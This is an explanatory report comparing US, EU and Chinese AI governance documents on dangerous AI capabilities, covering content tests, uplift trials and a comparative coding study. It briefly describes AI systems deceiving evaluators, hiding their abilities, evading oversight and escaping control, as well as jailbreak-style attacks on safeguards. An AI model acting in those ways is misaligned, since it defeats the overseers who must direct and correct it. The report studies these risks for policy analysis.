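# How Western and Chinese AI governance documents define and rank dangerous AI capabilities

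## The documents and who issues them

AI governance documents are the laws, technical standards, official frameworks and company policies that set out what AI developers should or must do. Since 2023, governments, companies and research institutes in the United States and China have listed in many of these documents the dangerous things an advanced AI model might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, manipulating people, or acting beyond anyone's control. The American and Chinese lists overlap a good deal but define and rank the dangers differently, and commentators tend to read those differences as evidence of what each country thinks about AI. How far a document can serve as such evidence depends on who wrote it, for whom, and how binding it is.

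Most of the documents deal with frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Lawmakers need a more precise threshold, so they use the amount of computation used in training. California's statute starts at 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, so the European rules can cover a model that California's do not.

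An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese developers increasingly promote such models, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the parameters of their leading models. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, notes that users can remove or weaken an open model's protections and that nobody can deliver a fix to every copy. It also criticizes closed models because the company alone designs the protections and outsiders struggle to audit them.

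English speakers distinguish AI safety, roughly the prevention of accidents and unintended behaviour, from AI security, the defence against deliberate attack or abuse. Chinese uses one word for both, *anquan* (安全), and translators render it differently. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard in 2025 whose Chinese drafters gave it an English title beginning "Basic security requirements". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University translated the same text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), reasoning that it mostly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. TC260, the committee that administers the standard, also uses "safety" for *anquan* in the English title of its AI Safety Governance Framework. In version 3.0 of that framework,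 the *anquan* risks range from a model's factual errors to foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips, so a reader who expects a text only about runaway machines or only about hackers will misjudge it.

In Washington, the choice between the two words has become a political signal. The Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, and a year later its standards agency removed "safety" from the name of an associated industry consortium. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) links the second change to President Trump's AI policy. A Chinese official could not send the same signal by swapping one word for the other. Counting how often "safety" occurs in the two sets of documents therefore measures very little.

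### The American and European documents

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It bound federal agencies and, through the Defense Production Act, required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The order commissioned two non-binding texts that outlasted it, both from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. AI 600-1, published in July 2024, describes the risks of generative AI for any organisation that builds or uses it, and supplements NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework. AI 800-1 gives developers guidance on preventing deliberate misuse of powerful models. NIST released public drafts of it in July 2024 and January 2025.

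The White House set out the new administration's AI policy in America's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The plan directs agencies and creates no duties for developers. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* notes that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in it, though similar concerns appear under names such as "control", "robustness" and "novel national security risks". The plan also called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity policy and climate change from its risk management framework, on which AI 600-1 is based. The plan still guided NIST's work in 2026, when the agency cited it as the reason for renaming the consortium.

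The plan assigns much of the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST formerly called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators examine models before release. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI has conducted more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model itself can do.

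CAISI has expertise but very little power. No one in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a September order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". An Associated Press report of 8 November, carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The report also said that it had no permanent head and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency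 officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three of them would move there outright. For the comparison with China, the ban on publication matters most, because without new test reports, policy papers are the main public evidence of how the federal government ranks the dangers.

Binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The act is weaker than an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed after industry objections. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the sponsor had to give up third-party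 audits. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes comparable duties on large developers from 1 January 2027.

The federal government opposes such laws but has so far not displaced them. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order is not a statute, though, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists no federal statute among the past year's attempts to override state laws. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of its two sponsors now wants stronger state rules to survive. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026)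 covered the dispute on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

The most detailed American lists of dangerous capabilities are in companies' frontier safety frameworks, published policies in which a developer names the capabilities it worries about, the level at which each becomes serious, and the safeguards that then apply. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and a rewritten version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. OpenAI (2023) released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting version 2 in August 2026, after a new model, Astra, came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattack.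 Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented the third edition in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025.

All of these documents began as voluntary promises. California now requires large developers to have and publish one, but each company still decides what its document says.

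The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI affects American companies in a similar way. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the code to show that it meets its legally binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

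### The Chinese documents

Four bodies produce most of China's official and semi-official texts. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260, which writes technical standards, formally belongs to the Standardization Administration but works under the CAC's guidance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tests models and publishes reports on AI risk and governance, which are expert advice with no legal force. CAICT also runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, through which 17 firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary AI Safety Commitments in December 2024.

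In July 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued binding interim measures. Under these, a company offering generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In February 2024, TC260 issued technical document TC260-003, which explains how to carry out the assessment. AGORA reproduces it in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

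A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, grew out of that document. The two state standards bodies issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Some forty organisations drafted it, including companies that must meet it, such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as well as Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The "T" in its number stands for the Chinese word for "recommended", and PAI's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)*, an entry in an online register of AI rules, classes it as guidance. It carries more weight than that label suggests because, according to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so providers that need to file have a strong reason to meet it. However, the Georgetown translators doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

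TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024. According to its introduction, the framework aims to build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes and individuals, in line with the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 with a finer classification of risks and a scheme for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0, which supersedes both, came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The official notice, in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says that TC260 organised the work under the CAC's guidance, with research institutes and companies as co-drafters.

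No version of the framework is binding. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude that version 2.0 is nonetheless meant mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, rather than for a foreign audience. TC260 launched it at a domestic event instead of at the United Nations a week later, and within four months of the first version's release, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. However, version 2.0's official English translation and calls for international cooperation suggest that it was also written with foreign readers in mind. Version 3.0 fits the same pattern, but China has also used it in diplomacy. A foreign ministry spokesman cited it the day after its release when answering questions about warnings from American AI researchers (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders'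 Warnings*, 2026).

China also has an AI action plan from July 2025, the Global AI Governance Action Plan. It was released through the World AI Conference in Shanghai and is less closely tied to government policy than the American plan. A May 2026 policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, has more authority because the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued it jointly. A mandatory national standard on agent safety is being drafted.

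The nearest Chinese counterpart to the American company policies is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework for developers of general-purpose models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with state support, and Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, published it in July 2025.

### What each kind of text is evidence of

A voluntary company policy, a non-binding framework and a statute are different kinds of evidence about what a country thinks. A company policy shows what one company is willing to tell a particular audience. OpenAI has two such documents in use. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework tracks three areas of capability, which do not include manipulation. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. Its contents page lists the same four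 risk areas that the EU code singles out, including harmful manipulation. This difference does not necessarily mean that OpenAI changed its mind about manipulation, since the later document's readers included a European regulator.

A statute is stronger evidence, but only of what a particular legislature could pass. SB 53 reflects a political compromise in California, and the current federal government wants similar laws struck down. China's frameworks reflect what a group of experts close to the regulator considers worth preparing for. Sheehan and Singer caution that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that to change soon because a framework covers weapons or loss of control.

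Framework 3.0 is therefore better compared with NIST's risk management framework, as Sheehan and Singer do, than with SB 53. However, Beijing tends to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the US does. SB 53 should be compared with the CAC's filing rules, and the American company policies with the alliance's commitments and the Shanghai framework.

**The documents in order of first issue, with their standing in December 2026**

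| Date | Document | Issuer | Intended readers | Force | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Its own staff, the public | Company policy | Version 3.0 took effect Feb 2026 |
| 30 Oct 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | Federal agencies, largest developers | Binding | Trump rescinded it 20 Jan 2025 |
| 18 Dec 2023 | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Its own staff, the public | Company policy | Version 2 of Apr 2025; rewrite announced Aug 2026 |
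| Feb 2024 | TC260-003 | TC260 | Generative AI providers, regulators | Technical guidance for a compulsory assessment | GB/T 45654 succeeds it |
| May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Its own staff, the public | Company policy | Third edition, Sept 2025 |
| July 2024 | AI 600-1 | NIST | Builders and users of generative AI | Voluntary | White House called for revision of its parent framework |
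| July 2024 | AI 800-1 | AI Safety Institute (NIST) | Developers of powerful models | Voluntary | Second draft, Jan 2025 |
| 9 Sept 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Chinese agencies and developers; foreign governments | Not binding | History |
| Dec 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | Signatory companies | Voluntary | No legal force |
| Feb 2025 | Frontier AI Framework | Meta | Its own staff, the public | Company policy | California now requires large developers to publish one |
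| 25 Apr 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025 | State standards bodies; TC260 administers | Generative AI providers | "Recommended", but supports compulsory filing | In effect since 1 Nov 2025 |
| 10 July 2025 | Code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission | Developers selling in the EU | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | In use |
| 23 July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | White House | Federal agencies | Policy, not law | Current |
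| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Foreign governments | Not binding | Statement of direction |
| July 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI | Developers | Voluntary | No legal force |
| 15 Sept 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 | As for 1.0 | Not binding | History |
| 29 Sept 2025 | SB 53 | California | Frontier developers | Statute | In force since 1 Jan 2026 |
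| Dec 2025 | RAISE Act | New York | Large frontier developers | Statute | Takes effect 1 Jan 2027 |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | CAC and two other agencies | Agent developers | Government policy | Current; mandatory standard in drafting |
| 28 May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | Regulators, the public | Company policy written to meet legal duties | Current |
| 14 Sept 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | As for 1.0 | Not binding | Current |
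| Recurring | Reports on AI risk and governance | CAICT | Officials, industry | Expert advice | No legal force |

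## Dangerous capabilities and dangerous content as two definitions of the problem

American and European documents on frontier models mostly define danger by what a model enables people to do, or could do by itself, while China's binding rules on generative AI mostly define it by what a model outputs. Both definitions cover a recipe for a nerve agent. The capability definition covers it because someone who could not make the agent before may now be able to, and the content definition covers it because the text is forbidden, even if no reader has the skill to use it. The two definitions lead to different tests, and a model can pass one while failing the other.

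### The capability definition

The rescinded Executive Order 14110 contained an influential official version of the capability definition. It concerned the "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model with both civilian and dangerous uses. Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across a wide range of contexts. It also performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threatened national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of how a model might do so:

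- by making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- by evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Commentators often treat these as a three-part test, though the words "such as" left room for other dangers. A model met the definition even if its developer released it to users with technical safeguards against these uses, so a model that refused every question about nerve agents would still count as dangerous if it had the underlying knowledge.

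The EU code of practice covers the same three dangers and adds manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers from an American organisation that tests AI models, restates the code's four systemic risks:

- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials.
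- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

A model can add to cyber offence and CBRN risks by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or by significantly increasing the damage they can do. The distinction matters because a model might help a trained chemist but be of little use to a novice, or the reverse.

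METR's template also has developers consider more than a model's capabilities, including its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its circumstances, such as access to tools or a lack of oversight, allow it to do). The propensities include bias and hallucination (presenting false statements as fact), which also appear in TC260's framework.

"Lowering the barriers" needs a measure, and evaluators use uplift: how much more a person can do towards a harmful end with a model than with the tools already available. For a task that people either complete or fail, it is a subtraction:

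*uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with existing tools*

To estimate uplift, evaluators randomly assign people to two groups and set both the same task. One group gets the model, and the other has only existing tools, such as a search engine and textbooks. A model that only repeats a textbook provides little uplift, even if it answers a dangerous question. A weakness of this comparison is that once a capable open-weight model counts among the existing tools, a new model of similar ability will show almost no uplift, even though novices can do far more than they could before either model existed.

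A capability threshold specifies the safeguards a developer must have in place when a model reaches a given level of capability. METR's sample threshold for cyberattack concerns a model that can carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. The developer treats the threshold as reached when the model has a 50% success rate on offensive challenges that take a median expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer must be able to protect its parameters from most thieves. Before releasing it, the developer must verify the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber functions, monitor for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

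Refusal is thus one safeguard among several, and it does not affect whether the model has reached the threshold. METR points out that the EU code does not prescribe these particular levels, so developers can write their own. Under the code, though, every risk should have at least one level beyond what the developer's models can currently do, so that the safeguards are ready in advance.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before launching a model that reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks* reports that the company now also reviews safety cases before large-scale internal deployments. China's 2023 interim measures apply only to services offered to the public, so they do not cover internal deployments.

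### The content definition

Chinese regulators use the term "content security" for preventing unlawful or politically and socially harmful output. TC260-003, the technical document behind the CAC's security assessment, lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of political and moral principles | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography |
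| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violation of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of particular services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields such as medicine |

None of the 31 mentions weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. In the document's general provisions, TC260 tells providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But TC260 set no test questions or pass rate for these abilities, so a provider can complete the prescribed tests without measuring them.

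The tests use three banks of questions. The general bank contains at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The provider tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The refusal bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should decline to answer, drawn from the groups on socialist values and discrimination. The provider tests at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The non-refusal bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. The provider again tests at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. Without this last requirement, a provider could pass with a model that refused to discuss politics at all.

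Providers must apply the same definition to training data. They may not collect from a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful. When they inspect a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the full training set, at least 96% of the sampled items must be acceptable. GB/T 45654, the national standard that succeeded TC260-003, also relies on question banks and pass rates.

CAICT has extended this approach to hazardous chemicals, which Western developers treat as a matter of capability. It places them under content security, beside gambling and pornography. A question about a toxic compound therefore tests whether the model will discuss a forbidden subject, and the score does not measure whether the answer would help anyone make the compound.

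A content test can still be demanding. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, describes a benchmark that the institute launched with more than 30 other organisations. The benchmark has over a million test items and uses more than 20 methods of attack, including prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A model that refuses a direct request may well fail when the same request is disguised.

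### One model, two verdicts

In this example with invented results, evaluators ask a model 300 questions about toxic chemicals, and it refuses 288, or 96%. The model passes if they apply the 95% threshold that TC260-003 sets for its own refusal questions. They then run an uplift trial with a proxy task, which is a harmless task that requires similar skills, such as preparing a safe compound. Of the novices who have a search engine and textbooks, 5% succeed, compared with 7% of those who also have the model.

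The uplift is two percentage points, a 40% increase over the starting rate. If 10,000 novices made an attempt, 500 would succeed without the model and 700 with it.

Both results can be correct. Some novices may have rephrased a question until the model answered. Others may have asked questions that nobody would put in a refusal bank, such as why a mixture changed colour or how to keep a reaction cool. The refusal test scores each question separately, so it cannot detect help that accumulates over a long conversation. It also gives every question the same weight, so the score would be 96% whether the 12 questions that the model answered concerned the smell of a gas or the hardest step in making it.

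The trial produces one figure for the whole attempt and does not identify which answers helped, so the developer would not know what to block. The safe compound may be easier to make than a toxic one, and making a compound is only part of making a weapon. The trial also does not test whether the model produces racist abuse or political material that Chinese law forbids.

Small effects are also hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7% at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluators would need about 2,200 people in each group. With 100 in each, they would expect five successes in one group and seven in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. The refusal score is imprecise too. If the 300 questions are a random sample, a score of 96% is compatible with a true refusal rate of about 93% to 98%, so the true rate could be below the bar. However, a company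 can repeat a refusal test every time it updates its model, whereas it would struggle to recruit thousands of novices each time.

A pass rate is also easier to enforce. A regulator can check whether a model has reached 95%, but someone has to judge whether two extra successes per hundred attempts "significantly" lower a barrier. That judgement depends on how much harm a success would do, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. Two extra successes might be tolerable for a task that leads to petty vandalism but not for one that leads to mass poisoning.

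The gap between the two methods widens if the developer releases the model's parameters, because anyone can then train the refusals away. The 96% applies only to unaltered copies. To find out what a determined user could do, evaluators would have to repeat the uplift trial on a copy without refusals, and they might find a much larger effect.

### Inherent, application and derivative risks

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework does not fit neatly under either definition, because it sorts risks by their origin. In version 3.0, TC260 describes three classes:

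- **Inherent risks** come from flaws in the technology itself, including its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Hallucination, bias and poisoned training data belong here.
- **Application risks** arise when people use AI as a tool and misuse or abuse it, or when it goes wrong in use.
- **Derivative risks** are the wider effects of AI on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to the possibility that it escapes human control.

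TC260 classifies risks by origin, so the same danger can appear in several classes. Loss of control is the clearest example. TC260 lists models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions as inherent risks, agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative as application risks, and AI's escape from human control as a derivative risk. A reader who looked only at the derivative risks would underestimate how much attention TC260 gives to loss of control.

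TC260 also uses both definitions of danger. It describes illegal output in the language of content security, as a possible result of malicious prompts and unsuitable training data. In its entry on cyberattack, it warns that AI greatly lowers the technical barrier, so that an attacker can carry out a complex operation by giving instructions in ordinary language. This describes uplift, though the entry does not include a way to measure it.

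Sources disagree about how the classification developed. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) lists two classes of risk in version 1.0, inherent and application. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, gives the same two classes for version 1.0 in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview about the new edition. He says attention to derivative risks, such as effects on employment and ethics, began with version 2.0. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 already had all three classes.

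The disagreement is probably about labels. According to *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, version 1.0 already covered applications in four domains: network, real-world, cognitive and ethical. Geopolitechs' examples of derivative risk in that version, such as job losses and an AI that becomes self-aware, would fit in the ethical domain. TC260 seems to have had these concerns from the start and given them their own class a year later.

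Version 3.0 keeps the three classes but changes their contents. Most visibly, it adds separate treatment of agents and embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other physical machines) under application risks. For agents, TC260 lists the abuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. For embodied AI, it lists perception errors, physical injury, harmful emotional dependence on humanlike machines, and failures that spread through a group of robots. Wen says the change was made because what an agent does online can now have consequences in the physical world.

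The content definition fits agents poorly because they can do damage without producing objectionable text. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a commentary by lawyers on China's May 2026 policy on agents, distinguishes a system that produces the wrong text from one that takes the wrong action. Its hypothetical example is a customer-service agent that should only look up orders but issues a refund because its permissions are too broad. The agent's messages to the customer could all be polite, accurate and lawful, and testing it with a bank of forbidden questions would not reveal the fault.

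OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, argues that China has moved the unit of governance from the model to the actor. It cites an appendix in version 3.0 under which each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves high-risk operations, and the operator withdraws the agent's credentials when retiring it. These measures resemble how a company manages staff, but the claim goes too far because TC260 still devotes the whole inherent class to models, algorithms, data and infrastructure.

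### Where the contrast weakens

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework uses two kinds of limit, which work much like Western thresholds. A yellow line is an early-warning indicator, and a red line marks a risk that the developer should not tolerate. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where the developer can deploy it as usual and keep monitoring it. If a model crosses the yellow line, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control deployment. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

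The Chinese framework's safeguards become stricter as the model becomes more dangerous, much as in METR's template. The researchers consider a model's capability together with the setting in which it is used and the source of the threat, which is close to METR's attention to affordances. Their framework shows that influential Chinese researchers think in terms of capability thresholds, but the CAC's filing system still relies on content tests.

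Semi-official bodies have also adopted parts of the capability approach. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers found that version 2.0 of TC260's framework dealt more fully with CBRN misuse while keeping the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. CAICT has been less consistent. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, notes that the institute's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, also tested for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Later updates covered less, and the one for early 2025 reported only on hallucination. CAICT says its 2025 redesign of the benchmark has a frontier dimension alongside content, protection, application and scenario.

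In November 2025 CAICT also published tests of 15 open-source coding models that came close to combining the two methods. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the evaluators measured how often the models rejected malicious requests and how often non-experts could obtain working attack code, which happened in 32.7% of attempts. Measuring uplift would also require testing how often the same people could obtain such code without the models.

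Western institutions also treat some content as dangerous. NIST's AI 600-1 lists 12 risks of generative AI, including hateful content, obscene material and breaches of intellectual property. Its entry on weapons, "CBRN information or capabilities", combines both definitions in one heading. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, scores models on 12 categories of hazard, which include indiscriminate weapons, defamation and sexual content. CAICT similarly groups chemicals with pornography.

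American developers also ban many kinds of content through their usage policies and train their models to refuse accordingly. Comparisons with China rarely include these rules because the companies keep them separate from their frontier safety frameworks. Comparing a frontier safety framework with TC260-003 therefore exaggerates the difference between the two countries' rules, since the American document covers catastrophe and the Chinese one covers everyday compliance. The countries do differ in who draws up the list of prohibited content. American companies largely decide for themselves which lawful content to refuse, while a Chinese provider starts from a list written under the regulator's guidance that puts political offences first.

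The OhmyNews commentary contrasts an American focus on how powerful a model is with a much broader Chinese list of concerns, which includes threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare", information cocoons (the narrowing of what people see as algorithms adapt to their choices), damage to cultural diversity and pressure on carbon targets. It says American documents cover none of these. This is true of ideological security, but AI 600-1 covers environmental impacts and the integrity of information. The commentary bases its account of American concerns on debates in Congress about frontier models, which would not be expected to cover those two topics.

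CAICT has nevertheless drawn a similar but narrower contrast. According to AI Safety in China's summary, CAICT's November 2025 report said that Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks use overlapping methods but focus on different subjects. Foreign benchmarks emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's January 2026 report divides the field similarly, placing the content tests of CAICT's own alliance under one heading and capability-threshold evaluations by METR and American companies under another.

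CAICT's observation is credible because the institute runs one of the main Chinese benchmarks, but it concerns what evaluators measure, not which risks experts worry about. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Outlook India that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. His organisation co-published the framework with yellow and red lines, so it has an interest in emphasising common ground. Still, his view is compatible with CAICT's. A Chinese company whose chatbot could sway public opinion needs good content scores to file with the regulator, but TC260-003 does not require it to measure uplift, even if its own researchers are concerned about chemical weapons.

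## What systematic comparisons of the documents have found

Selecting one Chinese and one American passage on biological weapons can make the two countries seem aligned. To avoid this kind of selective comparison, researchers first fix the set of documents, then sort every relevant passage into categories (a step called coding), and then compare the two sides. *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to American and Chinese documents. The paper was presented at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and its co-authors include Jeffrey Ding of the ChinAI newsletter.

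### Forty-four documents and four dangers

The researchers collected 44 policy and corporate governance documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They adapted their categories from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They extracted 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American, and graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

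They aimed to find subjects that the two governments could usefully discuss, so a high grade means that both sides address a danger, not that they rank it equally high.

Chinese and American documents overlapped moderately on dangerous capabilities overall, but the degree of overlap varied widely between individual dangers. It was quite strong on CBRN weapons, and there was some overlap on cyberattack. Chinese documents showed only limited recognition of persuasion as a danger, and they mentioned autonomy far less often than American documents did.

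The researchers rarely found a Chinese text that treats persuasion as a potentially dangerous model capability, although Chinese regulators worry a great deal about influence over public opinion. The CAC's filing rule, for example, applies to services that could shape public opinion.

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the study also found that American developers defined dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks and tested for them, while Chinese developers acknowledged these practices but had not systematically adopted them.

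### How much weight the grades can bear

Siddiqui and colleagues report no measure of inter-coder reliability, which is how far two people who code the same passages independently agree. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

If two coders agree on 80% of passages and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. Without a kappa figure, readers can't tell how many of the 430 quotations a second team would have categorized differently. The missing figure matters little for CBRN, since a passage on nerve agents is hard to mistake for anything else, but it matters more for persuasion, where a coder has to decide whether a sentence about misleading the public concerns a model's ability or only false content.

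The American documents also yielded more quotations each, 13.5 on average compared with eight for the Chinese ones, so which side mentions a danger "more often" can depend on whether mentions are measured as a share of quotations or per document. In a hypothetical case where each side had ten quotations on autonomy, they would make up 5.3% of the American quotations and 4.1% of the Chinese, but the American rate per document would be more than twice the Chinese one. A finding of "far rarer" probably holds under either calculation, but a finer ranking might not.

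Of the 189 American quotations, 161 come from executive branch documents, prominently Executive Order 14110. The other 28 come from all other American sources, including companies. The researchers covered three American companies and 13 Chinese corporate documents, so their contrast between the two industries is based on little American evidence and could easily reflect the habits of three unusually safety-minded developers.

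They also left out think-tank reports and international declarations. Leaving out declarations is defensible, because a text that both governments signed would automatically count as overlap. Leaving out think-tank reports probably omits more relevant material on the Chinese side, where much of the discussion of extreme risks in 2023 and 2024 took place among researchers and advisers rather than in regulations.

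The study describes its period well, but its most serious limit is that it is out of date. The researchers stopped collecting documents five months before TC260 released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and before Google DeepMind and Meta had published frameworks. Trump has since revoked Executive Order 14110, and newer versions or successors have replaced TC260-003 and the original policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

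### A taxonomy built from prohibitions

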